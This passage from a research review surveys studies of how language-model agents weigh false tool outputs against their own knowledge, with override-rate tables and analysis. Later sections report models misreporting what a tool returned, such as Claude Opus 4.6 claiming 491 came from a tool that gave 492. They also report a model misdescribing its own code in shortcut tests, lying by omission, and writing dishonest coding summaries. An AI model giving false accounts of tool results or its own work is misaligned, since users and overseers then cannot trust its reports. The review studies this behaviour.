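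The Calling Without Looking group also includes runs where a crop did serious harm, because the rule checks only whether the best gain in the run reached 0.01. If the crop of the boat had been the only one in its run, the rule would have put that run in the group, even though the crop made the model abandon the right answer. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the best crop's gain averaged −0.43. This can't change the shares much for that model, since only about ten of its runs in the group were unsaturated, but the label is wrong for some of them.

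A bigger problem is that the rule uses the right answer to sort the runs. A run counts as Calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model toward the right answer, and runs in which every crop moved it away go into another group. We'd therefore expect the Calibrated group to show a gain even if helpful and harmful crops were equally common overall. Sorting by the absolute size of the gain would separate runs in which the crops mattered from those in which they didn't, and the tester could then check whether the crops helped.

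Some evidence for the groups doesn't depend on the probabilities. In about 58% of Calling Without Looking runs, the model had already written its final answer in its reasoning before calling the tool, compared with 28% of Calibrated runs.

Raising the audit's cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05 only lowers the Calibrated share from 45.0% to 39.3% for Mini-o3 and from 20.9% to 20.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The higher cutoff is worth testing because 0.01 seems too fine for an average of three random crops. When Peng and colleagues treated random crops as if they were real ones, they had to set their own cutoff at 0.05 to keep false positives below 3%. The saturation threshold has more influence. As it moves from 0.80 to 0.99, Mini-o3's Calibrated share rises from 33.0% to 52.4%, and that group's contribution to the model's 5.5-point gain rises from 2.0 to 3.5 points. At the lowest setting, most of the gain comes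 from outside the Calibrated group.

On HR-Bench 4K, which has 800 questions, the Calibrated group contributed 3.4 of the 4.8 points for Mini-o3 and 4.4 of the 5.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's average Visual Evidence Gain was 0.036, much lower than on V*, though the tool helped the model almost as much as it did on V*.

### From a preference to a final answer

Visual Evidence Gain measures the model's preference immediately after a crop, before the model has written anything about the crop. In a normal run, the model would usually reason about the crop and might crop again before answering. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the measure as a local estimate, not the full effect on the final answer.

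They defend the reading by arguing that a model picks its option letter from these same probabilities when it writes an answer. The probabilities can also show a shift too small to change the letter. However, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first token (the first piece of text a model produces) often misrepresent the answer that chat models go on to write. The mismatch should be smaller here because the marker leaves the model little to write except an answer, but the missing reasoning is still a problem.

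Peng and colleagues tested the link between probabilities and answers on 1,835 calls by seven agents on V*. For each call, they replaced the real crop with each of three random ones and checked whether the agent's answer changed. The answer changed in 33.3% of trials for calls that had passed both of their tests, and in 2.0% for calls that had failed both. The probabilities therefore predict which crops can change an answer, although the answer stayed the same in about two-thirds of trials even for calls that had passed.

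The effects of single crops also don't add up to the effect of the whole run. Peng and colleagues trained one model with a reward for right answers only, then made it answer after its first crop. It got 76.4% right, compared with 80.1% when it could finish. Something in the later reasoning or later crops helped, and a test that stops after the first crop doesn't measure that gain. With Mini-o3, a typical crop shifts the model's preference by only 0.063, yet a whole run of random crops lowers its accuracy to chance.

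### Questions without options, closed models and other tools

VisualProbe asks for free-form answers, so there are no option letters to compare. Wang and colleagues instead use the average log-probability of the tokens in the right answer. That score has no lower limit and doesn't compare the right answer with the most likely alternative, so the saturation threshold and the four groups don't apply. The median gain in correct runs was close to zero for DeepEyes (0.001), Mini-o3 (0.012) and Qwen3-VL-8B (0.017). This is surprising for Mini-o3, which gained 21.3 points from its tool on the same benchmark. A few very useful crops may have produced most of that gain without moving the median much.

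Closed models are harder to test this way, because the tester needs to see the token probabilities and edit a run partway through. OpenAI's o3 allows neither. Removing a tool or replacing all its outputs requires much less access, and Chen and colleagues did both with GPT-5.4. A tester who can edit the run but can't see the probabilities could estimate them by sampling many answers after each version of a crop. This would be expensive, because the tester would need roughly 1,600 samples per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in a probability near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level.

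The audit covers only cropping. A random crop is a convenient neutral replacement because it comes from the same picture and has the same size and format. Wang and colleagues suggest counterparts for other visual tools, such as text from a different part of the page for a tool that reads text. For search engines and calculators, one alternative is to delete an output. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) does this and measures how far the log-probability of the model's answer falls. In one example, where the answer was 111.86, the outputs of a document search, an exchange-rate tool and a calculator scored between 2.5 and 2.7, while those of four other tools scored between 0.2 and 1.1.

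The method clearly picks out the three outputs that led to the answer. But the other scores are well above zero, possibly because deleting any output disturbs the prompt. Replacing each output with one in the same format, instead of deleting it, would help to rule that out. The method measures support for whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so a false output that misled the model would get a high score.

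## How often do false tool outputs displace right answers?

To see whether a model would give up a right answer for a specific wrong one, a tester has to show it a false output. Sun and colleagues did this in 2024 with 300 generated arithmetic problems, each with three random whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The models didn't call a calculator themselves, because each prompt already contained a problem and a calculator's output, which was either correct or had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign.

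| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Sun and colleagues put the largest loss at 47%, but in their results GPT-3.5 scored 62.6 points lower with the broken calculator than at its best without one. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the best scores came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, usually with worked examples. When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, the broken calculator lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 34 points and GPT-4's by 3, while Gemini 1.5 scored slightly higher with it.

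The researchers concluded that models tend to trust tools too much, copying wrong results and sometimes inventing justifications for them. But the models were much better at judging a result than at replacing it. When they only had to accept or reject results, half of which were false, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%. They rejected a false result more often when more of its characters differed from the right one. The numerical size of the error mattered less. The larger models rejected most false results even on problems they couldn't solve, so it was reasonable at the time to think that excessive trust might fade as models improved.

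### Fourteen models and three tools

False tool outputs still displaced right answers in a much larger test that Yang and colleagues ran in September 2026, with 14 models that made their own tool calls. For web search, they used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions that labels each answer by how fast it changes. For the code executor, they wrote 300 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of six operations. The false search results and false numbers were those described earlier.

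The third tool was a sub-agent, a second language model that the first one can call to do part of a task. The user asked for summaries of three documents, and the sub-agent returned five sentences on each without the original text. The researchers used 45 papers and nineteenth-century novels and replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the false summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, describes the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

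These are the averages across the 14 models when the false content was plausible:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When a model could answer a question by itself, a false search result still displaced the right answer more than half the time. The models did take some account of what they knew. Given the search averages, they must have adopted false values more often, roughly 80% of the time, on questions they couldn't answer. The sub-agent's override rate is the least certain of the three (95% confidence interval 14.9% to 40.7%) because it comes from only 45 documents.

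Override rates vary widely between models, and the same model can have a low rate with one tool and a high rate with another. Muse-Glimmer-30B had a rate of 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with search. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate with both tools, at 60.2% and 76.4% respectively. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with search, but false outputs still displaced 21.3% of its right answers.

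Most of these models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models, once without search and once with false search results.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5–50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6–54.5% |
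| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6–54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8–46.8% |

Grok 4.6, for example, gave up 22 of its 63 right answers. The intervals are far too wide to rank the four models. All four rates are below the 56.4% average in the main test, and they may still be too high, because lucky guesses in the single run without search count as answers the model knew. The study didn't test OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models as agents, so the rates for the latest models could be lower.

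### What raises or lowers the rate

In search, the plausibility of the false value mattered most. On questions the models could answer alone, they adopted 56.4% of the plausible values, 26.8% of the invented names and extreme numbers, and 6.6% of the answers taken from unrelated questions.

With the code executor, the override rate fell only from 33.5% for plausible errors to 22.7% for gross errors, those that changed the result by more than a factor of two. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-OSS-120B adopted even the gross errors on more than half of the problems they could solve.

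Reversing the sign lowered the override rate much more. With plausible errors, the rate was 50.9% when the sign was correct and 15.5% when it was reversed.

An average can make a model look moderately cautious when it rejects one kind of false result and adopts nearly all the others. This happened on the exponentiation problems. They all raise one positive number to the power of another, so a negative result is impossible. Gemma 4 31B adopted 48% of the false results overall. About half of them had a reversed sign, and it adopted none of those, so it must have adopted at least 92% of the rest.

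The override rate ranged from 13.0% for addition to 57.7% for logarithms. This may be because a model can check an addition more easily than a logarithm without the tool.

How fast a fact changes affects adoption more than override:

| How fast the answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Deferring more on fast-changing facts makes sense, since a model's training data is more likely to be out of date. But the override rate was almost flat, meaning that when a model had the right answer, it gave up a permanent fact about as readily as one that could have changed last month. This suggests that most of the increase in deference comes from questions the models couldn't answer anyway.

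Larger models usually had lower override rates, though not with every tool. With search, the rate was 48.6% for Gemma 4 31B and 69.8% for the 12B version. With the sub-agent, the rates were 14.1% and 49.0%. With the code executor, both Gemma models had a rate of 14.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B had a slightly higher rate than GPT-OSS-20B, at 59.2% compared with 55.5%.

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, had a larger effect. It cut Qwen3-30B's override rate from 75.2% to 38.5% on search and from 52.2% to 37.0% on code. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 66.4% to 44.1% on search and from 34.0% to 17.0% on code. But with the sub-agent, both models' override rates rose slightly. A model can redo a calculation, but more reasoning may not help it check a claim about a document it can't see.

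### A tool, a user or a context passage

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same kind of false content without a tool call, presenting it either as something the user had found or as a passage under the heading "Context".

| Source of the false content | Override rate, from a tool | From the user | From a context passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
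| Document summary | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Calculation | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The models accepted false search results and summaries about as often from a tool as from other sources, and they accepted false search results most often from the context passage. In calculations, they almost never accepted a false number from the user, but they accepted it about two times in five when their own code returned it.

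The two conditions differ in ways that have little to do with trust, so the results don't necessarily show that models trust code executors far more than people. In the tool condition, the prompt includes an instruction to use the executor to solve the problem. Without a tool, the ordinary prompt has the model solve the problem itself, and a model that is already working through the calculation has less use for a number from the user.

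Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*. They took cases where a model had been confident and right but had changed its answer after using a tool. They extracted one misleading clue from each case and inserted it into several prompts, all with tools disabled. Averaged over three models, the clue changed 49.8% of answers when presented as tool output, 44.1% when presented as context, and 69.2% when presented as part of a reflection.

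These rates are high partly because the researchers selected cases in which the model had already gone wrong. The comparison between prompts is more useful, and it suggests that the label "tool" has only a small effect by itself. If so, most of the gap in the calculation tests probably comes from the instructions or from running code, rather than from the number's apparent source.

### Longer tasks and two false tools

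Yang and colleagues also ran three tests on tasks closer to practical work. The override rate was 47.3% on multi-step search questions, 21.4% on math word problems with a code executor, and 91.9% on questions about long documents, where a sub-agent reads the text and reports back.

The last figure is probably the easiest to excuse. The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right, and the models got 40.3% right without seeing the document. Many of the right answers that the false report displaced were therefore probably guesses. A model that is only guessing should normally follow a report from a sub-agent that has read the text.

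The researchers also tested tools in pairs. In each of 54 tasks, a model had to identify a fact about literature, use a table to turn it into a number, and then do a calculation. When the tools returned true values, the average accuracy of six models was between 98% and 99%. When both tools returned false values, it fell to 19.8% with search and a code executor, and to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor.

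This is about what we'd expect from the rates for each tool. The agents adopted the false fact in 62.6% of search cases and the false calculation in 52.7%. If the two were independent, the agents would adopt neither in about 18% of cases (0.374 × 0.473). Either error is enough to make the answer wrong, so an agent that resists each false output half the time will still fail most two-step tasks.

### The right value in the reasoning

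Yang and colleagues studied runs in which six models had adopted a plausible falsehood. They used another model to label the final reasoning in each run and counted how often the agent wrote down the right value before giving the user the false one. With the code executor, Qwen3-30B-Think mentioned the right value in 259 of 355 such runs (73.0%). Qwen3-235B-Think did so in 64.2%, and in 96.0% it noted some conflict with the tool's output. In search, the rates of mentioning the right value were much lower, at 17.6% for Qwen3-30B-Think and 28.5% for Qwen3-235B-Think.

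The conflict figures probably overstate how often the models suspected a false result, because the label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. People who labeled a sample of the search reasoning saw no conflict in about 16% of the cases where the automatic labeler had found one. The mentions of the right value are harder to dismiss, because in those runs the model had a correct number in its reasoning and still chose the false one.

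GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned the right value in fewer than 1% of their labeled code runs. But OpenAI supplies only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave such details out. Google also supplies summaries, and only eight were available for the two Gemini models' code runs, so the Gemini rates are almost uninformative.

### Following a tool that is often wrong

In these experiments, the testers changed the tool's outputs to make them false. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied a tool that makes many mistakes even when its outputs are unaltered. The task was to sort scientific papers into 40 subject categories. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item using information about the items linked to it, in this case by citations.

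They split the papers into three groups by how many of their linked papers were in the same category, then gave the network to an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Linked papers in the same category | Agent without a tool | Network alone | Agent with the network | Agent and network agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 97.6% |
| 30% to under 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 99.2% |

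The agent was instructed to consult its tools before answering, so its calls to the network were expected. More importantly, it almost never departed from the network's result, although the network was wrong on 29% to 70% of the papers. The agent could also request an anomaly score, which it had been told would be higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, it made only one call, took the category and answered.

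Wang and Vemuri argue that this deference lowered the agent's accuracy. On the most closely linked papers, an agent that could look up the known categories of neighboring papers scored 81%, ten points higher than the agent with the network. They describe the lookup as a better alternative that the agent left unused, but the agent with the network had no access to it. Its alternative was to rely on its own judgment, which was 13 to 29 points less accurate.

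The study's other measure of lost accuracy has a similar problem. It compares the agent with an "oracle" that picks, for each paper, whichever of three methods was right. The oracle beats the agent by 12 to 22 points, but picking this way requires the right answer in advance. A program trained to choose between the methods using information available at the time, including the network's confidence, averaged 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for the agent that followed the network. This suggests the network's mistakes were hard to predict. The agent's failure to check the anomaly score is better evidence of poor judgment, though the study doesn't report how well the score identifies mistakes.

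The paper's subtitle also claims that stronger models defer more. The evidence comes from four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model | Average agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% |

The smallest model could hardly use the tool. Among the others, almost all of the increase occurs between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the difference between the two largest is within the noise. The 1.5B model sometimes departed from the network's answers, but not usefully, since it scored 12 to 28 points lower than the network. It may just have been worse at copying the result.

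Models of similar size from other developers don't fit the claim that more capable models defer more. Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%, while Qwen2.5-7B agreed on 98% under the same English instructions. Model family clearly mattered more here than the difference in size between 3B and 7B. These are also small, old models, and in more recent tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models usually deferred less. The study is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B almost always follows this tool, but very weak evidence for the general claim.

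### When is it reasonable to defer?

Someone could fairly object that agents are supposed to believe their tools. Developers add a search engine because it is usually more reliable than the model's memory, and an agent that kept preferring its memory would gain little from the search engine.

Suppose a model's memory is right with probability p, a tool is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree,

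odds that the tool is right rather than the memory = q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)]

In the main search test, the models were right about 55% of the time without the tool. If ordinary searches were right 90% of the time, the odds when a search and a model disagreed would be (0.9 × 0.45) / (0.55 × 0.1), or about 7 to 1 in favor of the search. An agent that knew nothing more about the question should follow the search every time, so its override rate in a perturbation test would be 100%.

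The design of the search test makes deference even more reasonable. The researchers removed every detected trace of the right answer from the results, and further searches returned more edited pages. A person who remembered one answer, searched several times, and found support only for another might well change their mind. The override rate could be lower on the real web, where false claims usually appear alongside true ones.

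The case for deferring to the tool at first seems even stronger with a code executor, because a working Python interpreter almost never gets arithmetic wrong. If its result differs from the model's own calculation, the model has usually made the mistake. The prompt also told the model to use the tool.

But this argument applies only to outputs that give no sign of being wrong. A positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so a negative result is a sign of error even when the interpreter is usually reliable. The models could also have checked the tool easily. The broken executor multiplied every number it printed by the same factor, so computing 1 + 1 would have returned something other than 2. Deferring to a tool is much harder to defend when the model has already identified a conflict and could settle it with one more call.

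The override rate only partly separates reasonable deference from overreliance, because a model may have low confidence in a correct answer. In the sub-agent test, 15 of the papers came out after all 14 models had finished training, yet the models sometimes described the papers' main claims correctly without the tool. They had probably guessed from titles such as "Human ticklishness is a widespread, culturally shared and bodily organized sensory experience". The override rate was 49.4% on these papers and 18.8% on well-known older papers. This difference is consistent with models deferring more when they are less confident, as we'd hope.

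Other cases reflect worse on the models. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that will never change, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing false search results. To find out how often models abandon answers they have good reason to trust, a tester would need to measure their confidence before the tool call and report the override rate at each confidence level.

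Zhao and colleagues come close to this with a rule for when a tool should influence an answer. They work in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln[p / (1 − p)], and treat the final answer as a weighted average:

revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × own log-odds + λ × log-odds given the tool's evidence

All three log-odds refer to the right answer, and λ is the weight the model gives to the tool, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and the tool's evidence gives it 80%. With equal weights, the model's confidence falls to about 90%. The researchers prove that the best λ is zero if the model's own log-odds are at least as high as the tool's expected log-odds.

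The researchers then compared runs of Qwen3-Coder-30B with and without tools. Where the model's own support for the right answer was stronger, 15.2% of the comparisons went from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. Some of this difference is inevitable, because an answer can only go from right to wrong if it starts out right. When the researchers shuffled the changes in confidence between similar questions, about 10% of the first group still switched from favoring the right answer to favoring a wrong one, compared with 15.3% in the real data. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

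The rule has a more basic limitation as advice to an agent, because it depends on the model's confidence in the right answer, and the model doesn't know which answer is right. If the model is 95% sure of something false, following the rule will make it ignore a tool that could have corrected it. The rule explains when deferring to a tool does damage, but an agent can't apply it without reliable estimates of its own accuracy and the tool's.

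A correct tool output can also displace a right answer. In one case, the correct option included both 98,770 and an equivalent mathematical expression. Python confirmed that the two were equal, but the model switched to an option containing only the number.

Tests with planted falsehoods may also overstate how often everyday tool errors displace right answers. *ToolGate* (2026) examined mistakes that image-analysis tools made on their own. In 309 cases, the agent favored the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. This is far below the 56.4% for plausible false search results, perhaps because the agent could still see the image. The 13.9% is a rough estimate, because another model decided which outputs were wrong and two rounds of labeling disagreed on 35% of the cases. Some answers might also have changed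 for reasons unrelated to the error.

Too much distrust is also harmful. Zhang and colleagues found large benefits from working searches, which an agent would lose if it ignored them. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes models accepting some wrong tool results in mathematics and ignoring some right ones.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) measured excessive checking directly. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner or pay for a check. The prompts state how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios. In the 32 scenarios of one type where a check wasn't worth its price, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the check 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5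 bought it 29 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that would save them 0.046 on average.

Claude Sonnet 5 therefore checked too much in these scenarios, although it abandoned about a third of its right answers when given false search results. The partners here aren't tools, and the prompts describe how reliable they are, whereas search results normally come without such a description. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that a model has one general level of trust that is too high or too low. A model may become cautious when the prompt raises the possibility of error, but accept an ordinary-looking tool output when nothing suggests it could be wrong.

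An agent that can't tell which source is right can report the tool's value and add a sentence saying that it remembers or has calculated something else, so the user can check. Yang and colleagues found such a warning in only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the rate was 1.5%. Even if following the tool was often the right decision, it is much harder to justify not mentioning the conflict.

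## Why does a model sometimes report its own answer instead of the tool's?

A model can reject a false tool output and still mislead the user about what the tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model, describes such a case. Testers gave the model a math problem and a tool that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

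An automated audit had found several replies like this. When a tool returned something inaccurate or surprising, the model would typically claim that the tool had returned the more expected result. The researchers first looked at the model's internal activity and found patterns associated with bugs and deception, so they traced how the model had arrived at 491 to see whether it was lying on purpose.

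### Tracing the number back

A language model writes text one token at a time. It scores every candidate for the next token, and a higher score makes a candidate more likely. An attribution graph traces what raised those scores at one point in one piece of text. It consists of features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept, and links that show how strongly one feature influenced another. Researchers can follow the links backwards from the output to see which earlier parts of the text contributed to it.

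In this case, two chains of features led to the number the model reported. The user's message described the program that the tool would run, and the model worked out the result as it read the description. This activated a feature for numbers ending in 91 before the model called the tool. The tool then returned 492, which activated a feature for numbers ending in 92. When writing the number, the model drew on both results through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of its text. Attention to the tool output raised the score of 492 and attention to the earlier calculation raised the score of 491, which ended up higher, so the model wrote 491.

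The losing number can have plenty of support and still hardly ever appear, because the odds grow exponentially with the difference in scores:

Pr[491] / Pr[492] = e^(score of 491 − score of 492)

If 491 were ahead by 3, for example, the odds in its favor would be about 20 to 1.

Anthropic considers this explanation more benign than deception because the model could have written 491 without any plan to mislead. It had two numbers for the same place in the sentence and used the one it had calculated itself.

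This explains why the model wrote 491 rather than 492, but not why it attributed the number to the tool. With the right answer available, the model could have written that the tool returned 492 and that this looked wrong. Perhaps it had already begun a sentence about the tool's result and filled in the number with the most support, but the published graph doesn't cover the earlier choice to begin that sentence.

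### Signs of deception after the answer

Features related to deception and false information became active on the tokens after the model wrote 491. The researchers looked for further evidence in two ways.

First, they used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after "491", one of its descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." They also had the model write the user's next message, to see how it expected a user to react. It wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

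Anthropic concludes that the model gave its own answer without intending to deceive, then noticed the discrepancy and interpreted what it had done as misleading. The company has no evidence that this behavior leads to other kinds of deception, though it considers that a theoretical concern.

The evidence that the model registered a discrepancy is fairly good, because several methods support it. The evidence that it saw its own conduct as deceptive is weaker, because features for false information might become active when a model reads any text containing a false statement, whoever wrote it. The oracle's wording isn't reliable enough to settle the question. In another example from the same document, the oracle correctly recognized a line about a carrot as part of a rhyme that probably involved a rabbit, but it also suggested that the text came from a casual web page written between 2015 and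 2020.

As a control, the researchers could run the same conversation with a tool that really returned 491 and check whether the deception features and the doubting replies disappeared. It would also help to know whether any of these features were active before the answer. Earlier activity would suggest that the model had already detected the mismatch when it wrote 491, which would look much more like lying. Anthropic reports activity after the answer but doesn't say that there was none before it.

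### What one traced episode can support

The trace makes it plausible that a model can misreport a tool's output without intending to, but it can't show how many of the other misreports in the audit happened the same way. Anthropic builds these graphs from an approximate description of the model's activity, which may leave out some influences. It also doesn't report suppressing either route to see whether the number changed.

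Tool perturbation could test whether misreports come from an answer the model computed in advance, even without access to the model's internals. If they do, they should be common on problems the model can solve while reading and nearly absent on problems it can't. They should also become rarer if the tester hides the details of the calculation from the model until after the call.

Anthropic also examines internal activity across many transcripts. For Opus 4.6, it monitored features for concepts such as deception on a fraction of the model's later training transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a method from the company's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly some internal state, such as the belief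 that it is being tested, shaped what the model did. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher. The same procedure could be applied to misreported tool outputs to show how often the model had noticed the conflict before it answered.

### A right answer and a false report

Giving the right answer despite a faulty tool may be exactly what the user wants. Misstating what the tool returned is a separate act, and the usual scores confuse the two. Suppose the tool returns 492 and the user wants the solution to the problem:

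| Reply | Answer | Account of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 491. The tool returned 492, which looks wrong." | Right | True |
| "The answer is 491." | Right | None |
| "The tool returned 491." | Right | False |
| "The tool returned 492, so the answer is 492." | Wrong | True |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the first three replies. Nor does the adoption rate, because none of the three gives 492 as the answer. To catch the third reply, a tester has to compare what the model says about the tool with the log of what the tool returned.

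The false report can do damage even when the answer is right. A developer who asked for the calculation to test the tool would conclude that the tool works. If the model's own answer had been wrong, the user would have received a mistake that appeared to come from a calculator. Agents that adopt the tool's false value usually don't mention the conflict either, so in both cases the user usually doesn't learn that there were two answers.

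Other misreports probably have other causes. dave-engineer.pages.dev's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic planted fake search results that the user couldn't see, and the model sometimes lied by omission about Anthropic. Having two candidate numbers for one place in a sentence can't explain why a model leaves something out.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a case that looks more self-serving. In tests of whether models take forbidden shortcuts in programming tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code, and code with the reported numbers would have behaved differently. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice first suspected a bug in the automatic graders that had flagged the runs as cheating. The model was misreporting its own code rather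 than a tool's output, but a reviewer who trusted the report would have made the same kind of error as the developer with the broken calculator.

Anthropic's account of the 491 case gives no rate for misreported tool outputs, and the figures for newer models measure related behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. Hallucinating inputs means misrepresenting what the model was given, for example by inventing the content of a missing file (*Honesty & Hallucinations*). The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

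According to Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5, cited in Digital Applied (2026), the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summarizing coding work is closely related to reporting a tool's answer. But a long coding session gives a model many opportunities to overstate its success, so the rate for a single number returned by a calculator could be quite different.

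### When does the prior win?

The best-known measurements of when models stick to their own answers used passages of text rather than tool calls. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They asked six models each question without the passage, then again with versions of the passage that changed the answer by different amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly, significantly or comically wrong ones.

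The first three columns of figures below cover cases where the model answered correctly without the passage and the passage was false. The last column covers cases where the model answered incorrectly without the passage and the passage was right.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false value | Gave another answer | Kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
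| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% |

These are early 2024 models, and the Claude Opus in the table is several generations older than Opus 4.6. Even so, the last column shows that the models used some information about which source was correct. Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5% of the cases where it was right and the passage wrong, but in only 4.2% of the cases where it was wrong and the passage right. Part of that information came from the passages themselves, since many of the false values were absurd.

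The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, when asked which city Ivan Rybovalov was born in, GPT-4o accepted "Sevastopol" from an altered passage but not "Simpsonsopolis".

Without a passage, GPT-4o had answered Kharkiv, which was wrong. After reading the absurd version, which said "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which was right. It may have recognized the distorted name or found another clue in the text. On a question about a year, GPT-4o answered 1975 on its own, but 1977 after reading a passage that said 1987. So when a model doesn't repeat what a source contains, we can't assume it gave the answer it would have given alone.

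### Confidence and competing evidence

Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For the models that made token probabilities available, Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer given without a passage. For every 10-point rise in that average, the share of answers that followed the passage fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This relationship is fairly weak, since even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the share by only 45 points. It is also a correlation, and the questions that models answer confidently may differ in other ways, such as how much text about them appeared in training.

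The 491 case doesn't fit the pattern for error size. The tool's result was off by one, about 0.2%, and models usually adopt errors that small. Opus 4.6 may have reported its own answer because it was sure of its calculation. It may also have missed the discrepancy because it was so small, and a result of 4,920 might have made it stop and mention the problem.

Models also keep their own answer more often when the false value appears in only one of several documents. Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered passage and retested two models. GPT-4o adopted the false value in 38.3% of the cases where its own answer had been right, down from 58.2% in the matching run with a single passage. Claude Opus fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But the extra documents also made correct passages less effective. When only the passage was right, Claude Opus used the passage's answer 77.8% of the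 time, down from 90.1%.

Some of the added documents may have supported the model's own answer, making the model more likely to keep it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that models readily accept coherent evidence that contradicts their memory, but show a strong confirmation bias when some of the evidence agrees with it.

How much a model relies on a claim also depends on where the claim comes from. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, and gave them claims from a user and a document at the same time. Most models relied more on the document than on the user.

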